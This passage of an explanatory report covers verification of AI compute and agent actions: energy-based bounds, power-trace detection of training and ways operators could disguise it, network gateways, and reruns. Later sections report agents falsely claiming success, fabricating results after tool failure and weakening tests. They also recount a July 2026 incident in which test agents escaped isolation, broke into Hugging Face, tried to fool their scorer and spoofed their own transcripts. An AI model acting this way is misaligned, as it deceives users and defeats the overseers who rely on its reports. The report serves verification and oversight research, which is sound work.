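| The chip has the overhead of a machine in use, not a cold one | Variation in overhead falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

No verifier can meet the condition in the second row today. The chip could report its clock speed with a trustworthy signature, the data centre could lock the clock speed, or an outside sensor could measure it, but Kimpson and colleagues consider none of these methods ready for use. They give no value of β for this step, partly because they did not measure the effect of voltage.

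The third row depends on the second because rerunning the declared work only shows how much energy it uses on the verifier's chip at the verifier's clock speed. If the operator's chip ran at another speed, and therefore another voltage, the energy per operation could differ by a factor of about 1.5. Without a way to observe the clock, β stays at about 1, so the verifier would gain very little by repeating the work.

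The 0.05 pJ uncertainty in that row is also an assumption. The measured values agreed to within 2 or 3 percent on three more A100s, which supports assuming that chips of the same model differ little. If the verifier's hardware differed more, raising the uncertainty to 0.2 pJ, β would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

The next step, from 0.34 to 0.071, depends on assuming that the operator would want to do useful work. The 0.51 pJ in the original calculation is the energy used per operation when multiplying zeros, which produces nothing of value. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured part of a real language model, Pythia-6.9B, converted to 8-bit numbers and processing real text. In two configurations, it used 2.54 and 3.21 pJ per operation. Those are reasonable examples of useful work, but other useful work might use less energy per operation, and the verifier can't measure the energy used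 by work it can't observe.

In the last row, the chip is assumed to have been busy throughout the period with its data in memory, so it can't have had the overhead of a cold card. Overhead still accounts for about 70 percent of the remaining 0.059. A trusted on-site sensor that measured this overhead directly would reduce β to about 0.03.

Separately, the verifier could assume that the undeclared work uses a 16-bit format, as large training runs usually do. This lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.66 without knowing the clock, and to 0.23 if the verifier can also meet the conditions for rerunning the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues don't think that training a frontier model from scratch in 8-bit integers is practical. The assumption could be weaker on newer chips, which also offer 8-bit floating-point formats.

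### Limits of the evidence

Kimpson and colleagues measured energy with the A100's own counter, not an external meter. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for this counter on the A100, and the 5 percent allowance comes from NVIDIA's documentation for much older GPUs.

A real verifier would use an external meter, which would also measure power lost in voltage conversion and power used for cooling. Both raise β by adding to the uncertainty about overhead. A meter close to each chip would reduce this uncertainty, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that measuring individual chips precisely may require changes to the server's design and a sensor for each of thousands of chips. A few meters for a whole data centre would be much simpler to install, but the verifier would have to estimate and subtract the power used by all the other equipment.

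All the measurements come from one model of GPU in one cluster. The formulas should apply to other chips, but the values of β may not. The clock speed stayed within about 3 percent during the main test. An operator who can choose the clock speed could produce a wider range of energy per operation than appeared in the test, so even an upper limit of 1.16 may be too low.

β also relies on the assumption that the declared work ran. If the operator declared a job but never ran it, the job's energy and machine time would both be available for something else, and β doesn't account for that.

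The formula has not yet been extended to many chips, because an operator can divide the declared work among them in different ways. If the most favourable value of β, 0.059, applied to each of 100,000 chips, the undeclared work could equal roughly the full output of 5,900 chips. Even a small β would leave room for a substantial project in a large enough data centre.

### Why more detailed measurements could do better

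β uses only the total energy over a period and ignores when the chip drew it. If the energy per operation and the overhead could change freely from moment to moment, the timing would say nothing more about total computation. Real chips are more constrained. Their power can rise and fall only so fast, their clocks follow control rules, and they can't exceed their peak rate at any moment. The operator may also have declared a schedule. If an A100 was supposed to be idle from 02:00 to 03:00 and its overhead is at most 101 watts, a steady 200 watts during that hour would need an explanation even if the total for the day looked normal. Kimpson and colleagues expect a model of these constraints to lower the bound, but they have not built one.

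Other sensors could measure what a single power meter can't. Separate readings from a chip's supply lines might distinguish the power used by memory from the power used for arithmetic. An antenna beside the rack might detect the chip's clock frequency, because a circuit radiates at the frequency it switches at and at multiples of it. The verifier could then look up the corresponding voltage for that model of chip. Knowing the frequency and voltage would meet the main condition for rerunning the declared work, which could reduce β from about 1 to 0.34.

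## What can be verified across a whole data centre?

Companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, and a verifier may only be able to measure power at the cable that supplies the building. A meter there records the combined power use of all the chips as a single trace, and the operator can run a hidden job alongside permitted ones.

Mixing weakens some signals more than others. Suppose the power draw of each of 10,000 chips swings by 100 watts. If the swings are synchronised, the building's power swings by 1 megawatt (MW, a million watts). If they aren't, most of them cancel out and the total varies by only about 10 kilowatts, because the combined size of unsynchronised swings grows with the square root of the number of chips. Training a large model keeps its chips synchronised, because they have to exchange results before starting the next step.

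### Finding the rhythm of training

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tests whether a meter on a facility's supply could detect that rhythm. All of its power traces are simulated, using a published model of how AI training loads the electricity grid. In that model, each training step consists of computing followed by communication, when power drops by about 30 percent. A step takes between two-thirds of a second and two seconds. One large training run uses 90 percent of the simulated facility's peak AI power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. In the comparison traces, inference replaces the large run and the small jobs continue.

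A test for a fixed rhythm would be simple, but real runs speed up and slow down. Every step waits for the slowest GPU, so one overheating card or congested network link delays them all. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves, which follows a signal as its frequency drifts:

1. The program cuts a five-minute power trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
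2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies, from about 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second.
3. It gives each frequency a score relative to the middle value for that frame. A frequency at the middle value scores 0, and one 2.7 times as strong scores 1.
4. It looks for the path through the frames, with one frequency per frame, that has the highest total score. Each move to a neighbouring frequency costs one point, so the path follows a drifting rhythm but doesn't jump around after noise.
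5. It raises an alarm if the path's average score is above a threshold, which the researchers set so that 1 percent of the comparison traces would exceed it.

With no drift, a fixed-frequency test detected 98 percent of the training traces. With a typical drift of 0.4 cycles a second, it detected 23 percent, while the tracker still detected all of them. At the largest drift in the study, the tracker detected 96 percent.

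The meter can be modest, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With a one-second average, detection fell to 32 percent, because each average covers both the high and the low part of a step that lasts about a second. The plug meters described earlier that report once a second would be too slow. Two readings a second were enough only because the simulated meter had no filter to remove faster changes. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

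### Hiding the rhythm

The researchers also simulated eight ways for an operator to disguise the run, at 46 settings in total. The tracker detected at least 95 percent of traces at 43 of them. Adding random pauses between steps hid at most 24 percent of traces, and the setting that hid the most made each unit of training take 159 percent longer. Reducing the large run's share of the power to 20 percent hid no traces. But in that test the small training jobs grew to use the freed power, so the tracker may have been detecting those jobs instead of the large run.

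The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each step, so that no two steps lasted the same time. One version hid 73 percent of five-minute traces without slowing the chips down, but steps of very uneven size train a model less efficiently. In a real test with a 30-million-parameter model, the operator needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result, or 81 percent more after tuning. Nobody has measured this loss of efficiency for a model close in size to the largest ones.

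A training run lasts for days or months, so the verifier can combine many weak results. If each five-minute window were judged separately with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, an innocent facility would raise about three alarms a day from its 288 windows. The study instead keeps a running score, updated after each window. The score is multiplied by 5 if only 1 percent of innocent windows would look at least as suspicious, and by 0.7 if half of them would. The alarm sounds when the score passes 1,000, which would happen after five windows of the first kind in a row. This method raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days. Within a day, it caught 87 percent of the runs that used the 73 percent disguise. Most of the others would probably have escaped however long the verifier watched, because their scores did not grow on average.

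A large battery between the chips and the meter is a more worrying way to hide training. It could supply extra power during the computing phase and recharge during communication, so that the meter records a flat load. This would not slow the training, and a data centre might install such a battery anyway to protect the grid. The study did not simulate this method. The verifier could put a second meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, because the battery would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, the meters have to go there too.

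### Innocent loads that look like training

The tracker detects a regular rhythm, and training is only one possible cause. The researchers tested five simulated loads that were not training, using three more elaborate classifiers that had separated training from inference perfectly:

- a full training step that discards its result
- the calculations of a training step without the parameter update
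- a non-AI program with a similar cycle
- a GPU's power controller switching regularly between two levels
- inference requests that arrive in regular bursts

Every classifier labelled at least 97 percent of each load's traces as training, though some of these loads are ordinary. The power controller of an A100 that the researchers measured produced a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second whenever the GPU's load varied. Servers that do only prefill, or that work through a large batch of stored questions, might also have a regular cycle. A verifier could list the known innocent rhythms at each site, but an operator who knew the list could adjust a training run to match one of them.

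The false-alarm rates depend on real inference resembling the simulated inference, and this assumption is the weakest part of the evidence. The researchers built the model of inference themselves and have not compared it with any measured trace. The model of training is better supported because it uses published measurements, although its creators could not check it against facility data, which companies keep private.

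### Power accounting

A rhythm doesn't show how many chips are present. Power accounting addresses this by comparing the meter reading with the power a site should draw, given the chips and work the operator has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 chips of the H100 class draw about 10 MW, or 1 kW each. If an operator declares 10,000 such chips but the meter reads 12 MW, the extra 2 MW could come from 2,000 undeclared chips or from cooling on a hot day. If the verifier can predict the site's power only to within 5 percent, about 500 undeclared chips could go undetected, and more could if the declared chips were less busy than the operator claimed.

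The verifier can also count chip-hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes dividing the declared number of operations by the number one chip could realistically perform in an hour, then comparing the result with the hours the chips were running. For example, 10,000 A100s running for 30 days use 7.2 million chip-hours. At half their peak of 312 trillion operations a second, they would need 5.3 million chip-hours for a declared job of 3 × 10^24 operations. That would leave 1.9 million chip-hours unaccounted for, equivalent to about 2,600 chips working all month on something else.

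If the operator's software reached only 40 percent of the peak, the same job would account for 6.7 million chip-hours, and the gap would shrink to about 700 chips. So the verifier could mistake slow software for a hidden project. The report suggests helping honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with payment, but this would also mean sharing technical knowledge with a rival. Energy per operation varies too much to estimate operations directly from power, as described in the previous section.

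To make sure the meter covers every power supply, inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. They could also check whether the cooling equipment and the heat leaving the building are consistent with the metered power.

Power accounting at a known site can't reveal a second site that the operator never declared. Electricity companies could look for buildings with a high, steady load, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a 10 MW load is hard to tell apart from those of smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that size, which is probably too low. A site with 100 chips draws about 100 kW, similar to the load of each of millions of ordinary commercial customers. An operator could also generate power off the grid, where no electricity company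 would see it.

Satellite images are more useful for larger data centres, because cooling towers look out of place on a small building. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This was a single study, and it did not include data centres that anyone was trying to hide.

### Copying the network traffic

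Power readings say little about what a chip calculated. The data moving through the cables says much more, and a network tap is a device that copies it. A tap could go in one of three places:

| Place | What it would record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Between individual chips, or between a chip and its memory | Nearly all the data used in the work | The connections carry terabytes a second and often use private designs |
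| Between servers or racks | Data that the servers exchange | Around 100 gigabytes a second, and less detail |
| At the building's outside connection | Everything that enters or leaves | Nothing about work that stays inside |

Copying everything at the first two places is impractical. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that one tap could fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds or less, so a tap there would have to keep a random sample. The verifier would then have to check that sample against the declared program, for example by working out what traffic the program should produce and looking for differences, or by reconstructing the program from the traffic. The report describes this analysis as an unsolved problem.

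The outside connection carries much less data. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway device for that position. It would sit just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic, and handle each outgoing packet as follows:

1. It overwrites the parts of the packet's header that could carry a hidden message, such as port numbers and padding.
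2. It holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, because the operator could otherwise send a message through the timing of packets.
3. It calculates a hash of the contents of a group of packets and sends only the hash to the verifier.
4. The operator stores the contents. If the verifier later asks about a particular hash, the operator has to produce data that gives the same one.

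Some header fields need random values, and whoever chooses them could use them to send messages. The operator and the verifier therefore each commit to a number before either sees the other's, then reveal both. The device combines them by writing a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere, so 0110 and 1010 give 1100. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one of the two chose at random.

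Neither the verifier nor the operator has to trust the other's processor. The verifier supplies the processor that calculates the hashes, and the operator supplies another that controls when they leave the building. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, give each side a copy of what the other's processor sends. The operator can then confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody changed them on the way.

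A hash of very short data would reveal the data. If each packet contained a single token, the verifier could calculate the hashes of all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and look up which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest hashing, for example, 100 packets together, which makes guessing impractical.

The storage is affordable. For 100,000 GPUs producing 200 million tokens a second, the operator would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes a year, which would take €22.5 million worth of hard drives. The drives would be less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre, even though the estimate assumes a very wasteful data format.

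The gateway is meant to stop the results of a hidden job from leaving the building unnoticed. It can't stop the job from running, and it fails if there is any other way out, such as a radio link or a signal on the power line. It also doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, because users can type anything.

### Rerunning the declared work

A matching hash shows that the operator kept the data that passed through the gateway, but not that the declared model produced it. To check that, the verifier can rerun some of the work and compare the results. For inference, the verifier feeds a random sample of stored prompts to the declared model. For training, the verifier starts from one saved copy of the model, repeats the declared steps, and checks whether they produce the next saved copy.

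A small sample can be enough if false records are common. When a share p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, a verifier has a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in a thousand. The chance falls to 0.3 percent if only one in a million is false.

Even rare falsehoods in a training record can matter a great deal. An operator could join the records of two different runs and present them as one. If the record has 1,000 segments, only the one at the join is false, and rerunning ten segments chosen at random would find it about 1 percent of the time. The verifier therefore also needs tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment, such as looking for an abrupt jump in the model's parameters. An operator might also design data or code that leads to a chosen result without real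 training. Setting the starting parameters and the order of the data at random makes this harder, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that experiments on these defences have been limited and that new attacks may exist.

Power readings can't distinguish two models of the same design trained on different data, but a rerun can, because it tests the result itself. A rerun tests only work that the operator has declared, so the verifier still needs power accounting or network taps to look for undeclared work. The verifier also has to coordinate the two checks, because an operator could claim to have run the same job twice but run it only once. A rerun would succeed, and the false claim would free half the declared chip time for something else.

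### Why an honest rerun may not match

Even when the operator is honest, two runs of the same computation can give slightly different numbers, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A GPU may change the order of its additions depending on how many requests it processes together, and a tiny difference can change which token the model picks next.

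If the verifier tolerates small differences, the operator can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token, a figure from an earlier study that applied a strict check to one 30-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is fully busy and that the operator controls every answer. Even so, this leak is far larger than any other the researchers expect to remain in their design. Faked hardware failures, for instance, could carry only about a thousand bits a day.

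The differences may be avoidable. Cankaya and colleagues cite work from 2025 showing that inference already gives bit-for-bit identical results on the same hardware with the same software and batch size (the number of requests processed at once). They also report that the AI company DeepSeek released software in April 2026 that removes the effect of batch size in a large commercial model, supposedly with little loss of speed. An operator would then have to log exactly how the GPUs grouped the requests, and the verifier would need the same type of GPU. For training, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites experiments in which random hardware differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

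Needing the same chips is also a problem because the verifier may suspect that the chipmaker built in a secret weakness. Imitating an AI chip in software on trusted hardware would avoid this, but an expert interviewed for the report estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

### Cost, confidentiality and access

A facility power meter is the cheapest of these instruments and reveals the least. A few readings a second show when the site is busy, but not what its models or customers are writing. Meters closer to the chips would be more accurate, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that fitting one to nearly every chip would require millions of devices.

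Network taps and reruns involve data that companies guard closely, including customers' prompts and the models. For reruns, the report proposes a small "trusted cluster". The verifier would supply and secure the computers, while the operator would guard the outside of the room and limit what information leaves it. For taps and sensors, both sides would agree on a simple open design, and the operator could take apart a random sample of the devices to look for spying equipment. Inspectors could read the stored measurements on site with the operator's staff present, as nuclear inspectors do.

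These arrangements all require physical access, which the operator could refuse. Access is easier to imagine in a new building, where inspectors could watch the construction, than in one already full of working servers.

### What exists so far

Many of the parts exist, but mostly for other purposes or only on a small scale:

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the rhythm of training | A program tested on simulated traces | A test with an outside meter and many real GPUs |
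| Power accounting | Ordinary electricity meters | A reliable way to predict the power and time that declared work needs |
| Gateway device | A software simulation running at 39 megabits a second | A hardware device, and attempts by outside experts to defeat it |
| Taps inside the cluster | Proposals | Suitable taps, and a way to match traffic to declared work |
| Rerunning declared work | Small experiments, and software with repeatable results | Proven defences against faked records, and a trusted cluster |

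The gateway simulation would have to run about 2,500 times faster to handle one typical 100-gigabit connection. Cankaya and colleagues argue that this is realistic because other groups have built devices that clean packet headers at that speed. Stock exchanges, where some traders try to hide what they are doing, already use similar taps to record trades for regulators. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

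The legal basis is less developed than the technology. Cankaya and colleagues cite binding AI rules in China, the European Union and California, which they say cover acceptable uses, transparency and testing. They present their device as preparation for possible future agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements or ways to verify them. Four included devices outside the chips, such as power sensors or network taps, and three included rerunning declared work. In July 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* listed pilot programmes among the work that still needed to start, and suggested that AI companies could volunteer for them.

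## Can the logs of an AI agent's actions be checked independently?

An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by editing files, running programs or sending email. The model writes a request, known as a tool call. The software around the model, often called a harness, carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model then writes its next request or a final report to the user. A person who relies on an agent usually wants to know whether it took a particular action, such as sending an invoice, and they can't learn that by measuring how much a data centre computed.

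Three records may describe the action:

- **The agent's own account** is whatever it tells the user. The model writes this the same way it writes any other text, so nothing forces it to match what happened.
- **The harness log**, or transcript, lists the tool calls and their results, and often the model's written reasoning. A model that merely misdescribes its work doesn't change this log. But the operator controls the harness, so for an outside verifier it is still a self-reported log.
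- **An outside party's record** is one that another organisation keeps for its own purposes, such as an email provider's delivery log. It can pass the three tests of independence in the first section, as long as neither the operator nor the agent can alter it.

### "I ran the tests and they passed"

Agents that write software often finish with a claim about tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as intended. The claim has several parts. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) divides a similar claim about email into three: the agent called the email service, the service returned the stated results, and the agent described them correctly. Any of these can be false while the others are true.

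Suppose a harness log shows that an agent started the tests at 14:02. At 14:05 the test program reported 212 passes and 3 skipped tests. The agent edited a file at 14:07 and told the user at 14:09 that the tests had passed. The agent did run the tests, but it left out the three that were skipped, and nobody has tested the final version of the code. Each source can establish a different part of this:

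| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's account | That the agent made the claim | Whether any tests ran |
| Harness log | The command, its output and the later edit | Whether someone altered the log |
| Testing service run by another company | The result for an exact version of the code | Whether the agent ran the tests itself |
| Power trace | That the machine was busy from 14:02 to 14:05 | Which tests ran, what they returned, and why the agent ran them |

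A power trace is more useful for contradicting an agent's claim that it ran tests than for confirming it. If the tests normally take 40 minutes of heavy computation and the machine was idle all afternoon, they didn't run on it during that time. The meter has to be on the machine where the tests would have run, because the model often runs in a data centre while its tools run on another computer.

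The user can run the tests again. This shows whether the code passes now, which is usually what the user cares about, but not whether the agent ran the tests earlier. An agent could also make the tests pass by weakening them, so the user should compare the test files with an older copy.

### How often agents claim work they did not do

Researchers usually measure false claims by setting tasks whose end state a program can inspect, then comparing that state with what the agent reported. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) did this with simulated customer-service tasks and phone apps. The rate of false success claims ranged from 13 to 89 percent, depending on the model. In the customer-service tasks, the rate was 44 to 52 percent in ordinary settings but 3 percent where an independent process could verify the agent's actions. Independent checking may therefore prevent false claims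 as well as catch them, although the settings may have differed in other ways.

Agents that control robots make similar errors. *CodeActionBench* (2026) compared their reports with an independent verifier's results in 75 attempts per system. OpenAI's Astra model correctly reported 70.0 percent of its failures, while two systems using Anthropic's Opus models reported 36.8 and 29.3 percent of theirs. Some of the other failed attempts may have ended without any report rather than with a false claim of success. In a *RUIBench* (2026) comparison on only 30 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1 percent of its failed episodes, and OpenAI's Codex did so in 70.9 percent.

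In many of these cases, the agent may have acted as it said and misjudged the result. Claiming an action that never took place, or a result that no tool returned, is a more serious error. A 2025 survey, *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, uses the term "execution hallucinations" for claims of steps that the agent never performed. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on tasks with obstacles that the agents could not get past. The agents typically guessed results, ran unsupported simulations, switched to other information sources or created fake local files, without telling the user. Prompts discouraging this helped only a little.

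*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found a more easily corrected cause, which is that a failed tool's response may not be marked as a failure. When a tool failed, agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on that marking, and agents that were told the tool had failed reported it honestly. Telling agents about failures seems to work less well for whole tasks. In *RUIBench*, telling agents which individual actions had failed lowered the share of failed episodes that ended with the agent claiming completion only from 87.5 to 81.2 percent.

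How often agents misreport their actions is harder to estimate from everyday use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected users' descriptions of agent failures and classified 679 of them, or 10.3 percent, as cases where the agent gave a false account of what it had done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting the change as made. The collection includes only failures that users noticed and complained about, so it can't show how common false accounts are. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58 percent of the episodes of misaligned behaviour found, rather than of all sessions.

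### Who should decide that the work is done?

A second AI model can check the first one's claim, but its accuracy depends on the evidence it sees. In the customer-service tasks, AI judges treated an agent's confident wording as evidence of success. In the phone-app tasks, long, complicated sequences of actions misled them, even when the agent had only looked at the data and changed nothing. A judge that looked at physical evidence did better. For a subset of the robot tasks in *RUIBench*, a fresh judge saw only the final camera images that the agent had already received. It recognised 70.2 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 percent of Codex's, so in most of these cases the agent had the evidence but didn't use it properly.

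*Bounded Loops* (2026) proposes ignoring the agent's verdict and leaving the decision to a check that the agent can't modify. The check can be wrong, so someone has to measure how often it accepts bad work. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks but claims success on 92, including 32 of the 40 it failed. Then 32 of its 92 claims, or 35 percent, are false. If a separate check accepts all 60 good results and 5 percent of the 40 bad ones, 2 of the 62 accepted results, or about 3 percent, are bad.

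### The records behind the Hugging Face investigations

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies investigated, as did METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their reports are useful here because the investigators had different records of the same events.

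*Security incident disclosure* (2026), published by Hugging Face on 16 July, describes an initial analysis of more than 17,000 events recorded in the company's own security data. The company could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model the system used. A later timeline, quoted on Schneier's blog in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Many of the details came from the agents' own logs, some of which Hugging Face had recovered from an outside computer that the agents had taken over. Hugging Face then matched those actions with its platform logs. This independently checks the actions that reached its systems, but not what the agents did elsewhere.

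OpenAI had its agents' transcripts, storage from an internal package server that the agents had used as a message board, its own security alerts, and files from an account on an outside storage service. It had many of these records during the intrusion but didn't recognise what they showed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had software for monitoring agents' written reasoning but didn't run it on these tests. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

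METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, all supplied by OpenAI. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that the report discloses any important removals. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that it considered whether its report might discourage companies from inviting outside researchers.

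| Investigator | Main records | Source of the records | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Platform logs and some of the agents' logs | Its own systems and an outside computer | Activity inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Transcripts, message board, security alerts and stored files | Its own systems and an outside storage account | No monitoring of the agents' reasoning at the time |
| METR and Redwood | Transcripts and message board | OpenAI | Parts of many transcripts, messages sent elsewhere, and events outside the agreed dates |

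METR tested whether its data were complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Some of their transcripts had gaps, so METR estimated that it had a bit over 90 percent of the activity. This is a good test for accidental gaps, but it could not have revealed records missing from both the board and the transcripts.

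There was so much data that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made errors that METR did not notice for some time, including missing a large amount of data for one chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. METR could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled it.

### Where Hugging Face's records gave an independent check

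Hugging Face's records helped establish that the two companies were investigating the same intrusion. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the outside storage account and reported them to Hugging Face. OpenAI states in its technical report that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026) puts together a similar sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

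Two separate investigations are unlikely to find the same secret credentials by chance. This account of the exchange comes from OpenAI, which had little reason to invent evidence of its own responsibility. The two sides also agree that the intrusion ended on 13 July. Hugging Face reports that it cut off access that day, and METR found in OpenAI's transcripts that the agents lost access then.

An agent may still be able to alter a record kept by an outside party. According to OpenAI, agents gained full control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines. They could therefore have altered logs stored only on that machine, though not copies already sent somewhere they couldn't reach. Hugging Face says the agents read customer content from only five datasets. It is harder to confirm that they read no others than to confirm that they read those five.

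Some of the evidence was outside both companies' internal logs. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, analyses more than 500 files that agents had left in public repositories. HiddenLayer could study these files without relying on OpenAI's transcripts. However, the agents wrote the files, so a file is good evidence that they posted something but not that its contents were true.

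### Agents that altered their own transcripts

The harness log is normally a better record than the agent's account, because the agent doesn't write it. In this case, some agents found a way to interfere with it. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, that an agent ran one command but made it look as if it had run another. In one transcript, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then wait, but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" and it came back immediately.

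All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot. The transcripts showed the agents' preparations and the reasoning in which they discussed the deception. METR's software missed at least one known case, so the true number is probably higher. More careful tampering would also be harder to detect.

OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both could be true if OpenAI had not observed the cases METR found, or if its graders and monitors use a different log. METR's finding seems safer to rely on because METR gives a specific example. Sealing the log would only have preserved the false output.

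This makes it more important for someone else to hold a copy of the evidence. According to The Decoder, METR called on AI companies in late July to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers.

### Which claims can something outside check?

A verifier can sort an agent's claims by the kind of evidence that could contradict them:

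| Claim | Example | Possible check | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine was on or off, busy or idle | "The simulation ran for two hours" | Power meter | Does not identify the program |
| The agent dealt with another organisation's system | "I sent the invoice" or "I opened that file" | That organisation's log | Usually identifies an account, not who was using it |
| The work produced a certain output | "This program gives a total of 4,310" | Running it again | Does not show how the agent got the output |
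| The agent had a certain reason or intention | "I was trying to save space" | Nothing external at present | The main evidence is the model's own text |

One sentence in an agent's report can contain several kinds of claim. If an agent reports that it deleted a file because it was a duplicate, a backup can show that the file existed and whether it was a duplicate, but not why the agent deleted it. Claims that something did not happen are also harder to check. A log entry can prove that an agent opened a file, but a verifier needs a complete log of every way to reach the file to prove that the agent never opened it.

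Actions that stay inside the operator's own systems, such as reading a local file, leave no record with anyone else, and a network tap at the building's edge would miss them. For such actions, the verifier may have only the harness log and whatever changes the agent left behind.

Hugging Face concluded that the agents attacked to steal the solutions to their test, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. The access records fit either explanation, since the five datasets seemed to be related to the test. METR had the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face's platform logs could not provide.

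That reasoning is still a self-report, and a model's written explanation can leave out what led to its answer. It may be more reliable than usual here because the agents wrote openly about faking their transcripts. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" A model that expected investigators to read its reasoning might write something different.

The agents' behaviour provides some evidence of their motives that doesn't depend on what they wrote. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 percent. According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. This strongly suggests that agents went to the board because they were stuck, but the figures come from OpenAI's own records and don't show what the agents hoped to gain from the attack.

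Researchers could go further with an experiment that gives new agents the same tasks, tells some of them that the scorer does not read transcripts, and tests whether those agents stop trying to fake transcripts. METR could not have done this with the internal research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. Even a clear result would show what influences the model's behaviour in general, not why a particular agent acted as it did in July.
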